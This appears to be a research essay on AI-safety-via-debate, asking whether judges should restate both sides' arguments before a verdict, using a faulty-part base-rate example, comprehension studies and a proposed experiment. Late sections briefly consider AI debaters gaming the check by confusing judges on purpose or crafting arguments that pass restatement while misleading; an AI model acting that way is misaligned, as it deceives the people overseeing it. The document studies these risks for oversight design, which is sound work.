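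Judges should rate each step separately because a single rating could hide one missed inference. They shouldn't see the score for their restatement before the second rating, since a low score would probably lower that rating whether or not they had noticed a gap. After both ratings, researchers can show judges the score and let them reread the debate. Researchers can also give less weight to verdicts from judges who restated the arguments badly, or simply record how often judges overrate their understanding.

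### A debate about a flagged part

Suppose 1% of a factory's parts are faulty, and a test flags 99% of faulty parts but also 5% of sound ones. The test has just flagged a part, and the question is whether the part is probably faulty.

Alice says it is, because the test catches 99% of faults. Bob says it probably isn't. Out of 10,000 parts, he says, 100 are faulty, and the test flags 99 of those. The other 9,900 are sound, and the test flags 5% of them, which is 495. The share of flagged parts that are faulty is therefore:

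99 ÷ (99 + 495) ≈ 17%

Bob is right. Alice has confused the share of faulty parts that the test flags with the share of flagged parts that are faulty.

Two judges, Carol and Dan, restate Bob's argument. Carol writes that only about 17% of flagged parts are faulty, because faults are rare. Dan writes that sound parts are so numerous that those flagged by mistake outnumber all the faulty ones. Carol gives the right figure and one of Bob's premises but omits the step connecting them. Dan gives that step but no figures. A scorer looking for numbers and key phrases would prefer Carol's answer, while a scorer checking against a list of steps would prefer Dan's.

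Carol may still understand the argument but have written too little. Asking her what would change if 20% of parts were faulty can help settle this. The test would then flag 1,980 faulty parts and 400 sound ones out of 10,000, so about 83% of flagged parts would be faulty and Alice's answer would be right. If Carol has only memorised Bob's conclusion, she will probably say that a flagged part is still unlikely to be faulty. If she understands the argument, she should see that the answer changes and be able to say why, even if she doesn't work out the 83%.

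| What changes | Flagged parts that are faulty | Is a flagged part probably faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | No |
| 20% of parts are faulty | 83% | Yes |
| The test catches only 90% of faults | 15% | No |
| The test flags only 1% of sound parts | 50% | It is equally likely to be sound |

Asking more than one question helps, because a judge could guess that any change the scorer mentions must matter. Here, the result barely changes if the test catches fewer faults. A judge who understands Bob's argument can see that this is because there are still 495 false alarms, which far outnumber the faulty parts the test flags.

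### An open or a hidden transcript

Judges who can see the transcript while they restate it can copy phrases they don't understand. *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* notes that the benefits of summarising are inconsistent, partly because untrained learners often copy. Hiding the transcript makes copying harder, but it also tests memory. A judge might understand an argument perfectly and still forget whether the false alarm rate in it was 5% or 6%.

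A reasonable compromise would be to hide the debaters' arguments while the judge restates them but leave the basic figures on the screen, so that forgetting a number would not count against the judge. The judge could then see the whole transcript again before the verdict and reread the steps they had failed to restate.

### Restating at once or after a delay

The best evidence on when to restate comes from research on metacomprehension accuracy, which is how accurately people judge their own comprehension. In two experiments reported in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (2003), Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson had some students summarise each text immediately after reading it and others after a delay, while a control group wrote no summaries. In both experiments, the students who waited judged their comprehension much more accurately than the other two groups. In *Why Do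 Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, Anderson and Thiede again found an improvement only after a delay, with 87 students.

Writing a few keywords about a text some time after reading it also seems to help people judge how well they understood it. According to *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, this raised the correlation between adults' judgments and their scores from 0.27 to 0.70. At those correlations, adults would correctly pick which of two texts they scored higher on about 64% of the time without keywords and about 85% of the time with them. For sixth-graders, the correlation rose to about 0.40.

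A later meta-analysis suggests a smaller benefit. It covered delayed summaries and keywords along with other methods, such as drawing concept maps and telling readers to expect questions that require inferences. Across 26 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.14 in the control groups, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.41 in the groups that used one of the methods, equivalent to about 70%.

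The usual explanation for the delay's effect is that people forget the wording of a text faster than they forget what they understood from it. Someone who writes a summary immediately can draw on phrases they still remember, so they can write it easily even if they didn't understand the text. After a delay, they have to rely more on their understanding, so difficulty writing the summary is a better sign of a gap in it. The delay can be short. Students in these experiments typically read all the texts before summarising the first one, so a debate judge could read two or three debates and then restate each in turn.

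However, delayed summaries mostly help people judge how well they understand. In the meta-analysis, they had no reliable effect on comprehension itself. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, found that delayed self-ratings did not improve 210 readers' comprehension a week later either. Restating the arguments after a delay may therefore help judges notice that they don't understand them, but to reach a better verdict they would probably need to go back to the debate or ask the debaters a question.

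This research also compares people's judgments of several texts, but a debate judge needs to know which step of a single argument they have missed. Hildenbrand and colleagues' results suggest that identifying the missed step may be harder.

### Explaining while reading

A judge could also explain each step as they come to it instead of waiting until the end. Psychologists call this self-explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) recommends designing AI systems to support it, citing education research in which people learned by explaining material to themselves or others.

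Self-explanation is less reliable at helping people judge their own comprehension. The meta-analysis included only two studies of it, one with a clear benefit and one with none. The studies used similar methods, so it is hard to say why their results differed. Perhaps reading a difficult text for the first time leaves people too little attention to explain it well. Combining self-explanation with rereading consistently helped in other experiments. A judge might therefore do best to read the debate once and explain the steps on a second reading.

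### Who checks the restatement

Doctors and nurses use a form of restatement called teach-back. For example, they ask patients to say in their own words how they will take a new medicine, and explain it again if the patients get it wrong. In teach-back, a wrong answer counts as a sign that the explanation needs improving, so patients have little reason to feel tested.

The debater who made an argument could check the judge's restatement of it. Debaters know what they meant, and checking the restatement would also commit them to a specific claim. Suppose Carol, the judge, asks Alice, "Do you mean that because the test flags 99% of faulty parts, 99% of flagged parts are faulty?" If Alice says yes, Bob, her opponent, can point out the mistake. If she says no, she has to explain what does support her answer.

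But unlike a nurse, who wants the patient to understand, Alice wants Carol's vote. She has no reason to correct a restatement that makes her argument sound stronger than it is, and she may reject an accurate one that exposes its weakness. So we can't infer from the results of teach-back in hospitals how well it would work between a judge and a debater who is trying to win. An independent scorer should decide whether the restatement is accurate, treating the debaters' comments only as evidence.

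Another difficulty is that an independent scorer who understands the argument well enough to mark the restatement could apparently judge the debate too, which would make the original judge unnecessary. One answer is that the scorer only has to know what Alice said, not whether she is right. A model as capable as the debaters could therefore be a competent scorer even if nobody trusted it to pick the winner.

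What-if questions are harder to mark this way, because someone has to know what would follow. The debaters could propose questions, and the scorer could use only those whose answers both sides accept. If Alice and Bob disagree about what would happen with 20% faulty parts, the judge should hear that dispute as part of the debate. Agreement wouldn't help if both debaters were wrong, and a clever debater might refuse to agree on any question that exposed a weakness in their argument. Mueller and colleagues mention a simpler option from research on AI systems, which is to ask users why a system might fail. A judge could say where each side's argument is most likely to go wrong.

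### What debate researchers have tried

No published debate experiment seems to have required judges to restate the arguments before deciding. Khan and colleagues used the quality of people's explanations to choose judges, which is different from checking whether a judge has followed a particular debate. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the comprehension check and the optional explanation both came after the verdict, too late to affect it.

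Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They draw on research that proposes checklists to reduce courtroom judges' intuitive errors. Michael and colleagues recommend letting judges ask debaters for clarification and demand support for particular claims. Both would make judges engage with the arguments, but a judge who felt sure they understood could complete a checklist and ask no questions.

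### Comprehension audits for AI developers

Engineers who build AI systems can also approve work that they don't understand, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a related check, in which independent auditors select pieces of work and question the people responsible for them.

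The meeting would be rather like an oral thesis exam. It might last up to 90 minutes, and staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would get only short notice, so that they couldn't make up for months of inattention by cramming the night before. At least one person would have to answer adequately about each important part of the work. Nobody would have to explain things that the whole field doesn't understand, such as why a model behaves as it does. If a team failed, the company would pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team showed that it understood the work.

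Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose program tests versions of a model and promotes the best one. The team's leader describes the program well and justifies its scoring method. An auditor then asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the leader says the program leaves that run out of the ranking. In fact, the code replaces the missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Only the auditor's follow-up question reveals this gap in the leader's understanding. A judge's restatement could hide a gap in the same way.

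In another fictional case, an engineer gets an odd result, reruns the test and reports the normal result from the second run. He admits that he doesn't know what went wrong the first time, and his reasons for ignoring the first run are poor. He still passes because he knows what he did and what he left unexplained. A restatement scorer should likewise assess a judge's understanding separately from the quality of her decision. If Carol restates both arguments accurately and still votes for Alice, she has followed the debate but reached the wrong verdict.

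Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, in which two auditors would grade each meeting separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the audits had missed the gaps. Debate researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and giving some judges a transcript with a crucial step removed. A good test of comprehension should distinguish those judges from the ones who read the whole debate.

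### How restatement could fail

The simplest failure is parroting, where a judge repeats an argument without understanding it. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) makes a similar point about writers who accept a distinction suggested by a language model. Repeating the model's sentence doesn't show that a writer has grasped the distinction, but using it to work out what a new report means for their argument would. Judges have to do much the same when they answer what-if questions. These questions work only if the debaters don't know them in advance, since one of them could otherwise put the answers in a speech for the judge to memorise.

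Restating could also make judges believe a bad argument, since explaining why something might be true can raise people's confidence in it. Making judges restate both sides should reduce this risk but may not remove it. Alice's mistake about the faulty part fits into one sentence and sounds natural, while Bob's argument takes several steps and some arithmetic. If people believe what they find easy to say, restating both arguments could still favour Alice.

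Training would make this worse if it rewarded debaters for arguments that judges could restate well, because debaters would learn to write slogans. Even without that reward, if developers discarded the verdicts of judges who failed to restate the arguments, a debater who expected to lose could confuse the judge on purpose to avoid a defeat. Developers could penalise whichever debater the judge failed to understand, but that would also punish honest debaters whose subjects were difficult. It would be fairer to let the judge ask for a clearer explanation before anyone lost points, although this would take longer and might not stop a debater who is good at seeming helpful.

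Scorers may also favor restatements that are long or well written, or that agree with their own view of the answer. It would help to hide the judge's verdict from them and have them list the argument's steps before they read any restatements. Having two scorers mark each restatement independently would show how often they disagree, but not whether they share a bias. Judges writing in a second language might need to answer aloud or in their first language, so that the score reflects what they understood.

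### The price of checking

Explaining made participants take about four times as long in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. If restating slowed judges as much, a developer could collect four ordinary verdicts in the time it takes to get one with a restatement. Suppose ordinary judges are right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among four of them, with ties broken at random, would be right about 65% of the time. Restating would have to raise a single judge's accuracy above that 65% to be a better use of the time.

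In practice, judges who read the same misleading argument will often make the same mistake, so extra votes would help less than this calculation suggests. Weighting the votes may also help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with groups of human judges, accuracy with weighted voting rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Researchers could test whether giving more weight to judges with better restatements would raise accuracy further.

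A developer wouldn't have to check every verdict. If a judge fails to follow a quarter of debates, checking 17 of them at random gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

Bodkin and colleagues use this reasoning to plan their audits. It suits debate even better because a judge could restate a short debate in a few minutes, whereas their pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. Occasional checks can identify judges who often fail to follow the arguments, and may encourage all judges to read more carefully. But a developer can't use them to determine which unchecked verdicts to distrust.

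Discarding the verdicts of judges who fail would make the rest more accurate, at the cost of having fewer of them. Take the earlier example in which 60 of 100 judges follow the arguments and are right 85% of the time, while 40 guess. If a restatement test passes 90% of the judges who followed and 30% of those who guessed, 66 verdicts remain:

(54 × 85% + 12 × 50%) ÷ 66 ≈ 79%

Accuracy rises from 71% to 79%, but the developer loses a third of the verdicts. Those losses would probably be greatest on the hardest questions, where people most need debate. A developer who trained only on the remaining verdicts would mostly be rewarding good arguments about easy questions. Letting judges who fail reread the transcript and try again would preserve more verdicts. Alternatively, the developer could keep all the verdicts and treat those from judges who failed as close to 50% likely to be right.

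### When the judge is a language model

Restatement is much easier to require of a language model than of a human judge, and some researchers already ask models for something like it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs a model judge to quote each side's exact statements, explain how the main arguments connect to their supporting claims and look for contradictions. But models are very good at writing fluent summaries, so a good restatement may be weak evidence that a model can use the argument.

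Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. With the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when editing one. They misjudged whether something was an example of the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

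Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can probably recognise one. Models may misunderstand in ways that people don't, so a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence that it understands the concept. This may overstate the difference between models and people, since students who copy phrases into their summaries can also state things they can't use. Even so, a developer should not assume that a restatement test that works for people will work for models.

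All seven models are now out of date, and the best current models would probably do much better on these tasks. But a gap between stating and applying knowledge still appears in some newer tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models that can say what a person knows or believes can use this to predict and assess the person's behaviour. On one benchmark, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. On another, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third, one model did better on an applied task. The gap depends heavily on the model and the task, and prompting could close part of it.

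Developers can test a model judge more directly than they can test a person. They can change one premise in the transcript, run the model again and see whether its verdict changes as it should. If they change the debate about the flagged part so that 20% of parts are faulty, a judge that follows Bob's method should side with Alice. If they change only the test, so that it catches 90% of faults instead of 99%, the judge should still side with Bob. The model has no memory of the earlier version, so developers can repeat this with hundreds of small changes. They would need to update the debaters' speeches to match each change, because otherwise the model might respond to the inconsistent numbers instead of the changed premise.

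### An experiment on restatement

To find out whether restatement helps human judges, researchers could use debates like Carro and colleagues', in which two debaters each speak three times, for at most 100 words at a time. The questions should have known answers and be unfamiliar to the judges. In each debate, the argument for the wrong answer should contain one bad step, and the honest debater should clearly explain what is wrong with it. If judges still miss the flaw, a poor explanation by the honest debater can't be the reason.

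The researchers would randomly assign judges to five groups:

| Group | What judges do after reading and rating each step |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Decide immediately |
| Rereading | Reread the debate for about as long as a restatement takes |
| Restatement | Do a short unrelated task, then restate both sides without the transcript |
| What-if questions | Do the same short task, then answer what-if questions |
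| Both | Do the same short task, restate both sides, then answer what-if questions |

Everyone outside the verdict-only group would then re-rate their understanding of each step and get the transcript back before deciding. Nobody would see any marks before the verdict, so any benefit would have to come from the writing or answering the questions. After the verdict, all the judges would answer a new set of what-if questions about each step. Another small group would read debates with the explanation of the bad step removed. If they did as well on the final questions as people who had read the whole debate, the questions would measure general knowledge or reasoning ability instead of comprehension of the debate.

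The most important comparison is between restatement and rereading, since both give judges extra time with the argument. The researchers would need about 360 judges in each group, or 1,800 in total if each person judged one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Carro and colleagues' experiments had 507 people in total. A smaller study could still measure how often judges gave a step a high rating and then failed the questions about it, which would be worth knowing even if restatement didn't help.

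The results would favour restatement if more judges reached the right verdict than in the rereading group, or if accuracy stayed the same but the Brier score improved because judges who failed the final questions had become less confident. In either case, ratings should fall mainly for the steps that judges had misunderstood. If only the judges who answered what-if questions improved, developers could skip the restatement and just ask the questions.

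The results would count against restatement if judges lowered all their ratings by about the same amount and reached the same verdicts with the same confidence. It would be worse if judges became more confident in wrong verdicts after restating the arguments. If good restatements did not predict good answers to the what-if questions, the scorers would be rewarding something other than comprehension. And if many judges failed the questions but still chose the right answer for good reasons, like the judge in the dispute about functors, the test would require more understanding than debate needs.

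Even a good result would apply only to debaters who had not adapted to the test, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with arguments selected to beat the test. They could have a model write 20 versions of each wrong argument, try them on a separate group of judges, and keep the version that those judges restated best but still voted for. If restatement no longer helped against these arguments, developers shouldn't rely on it during training, though they might still use it to choose judges or to identify which parts of a debate people fail to follow.
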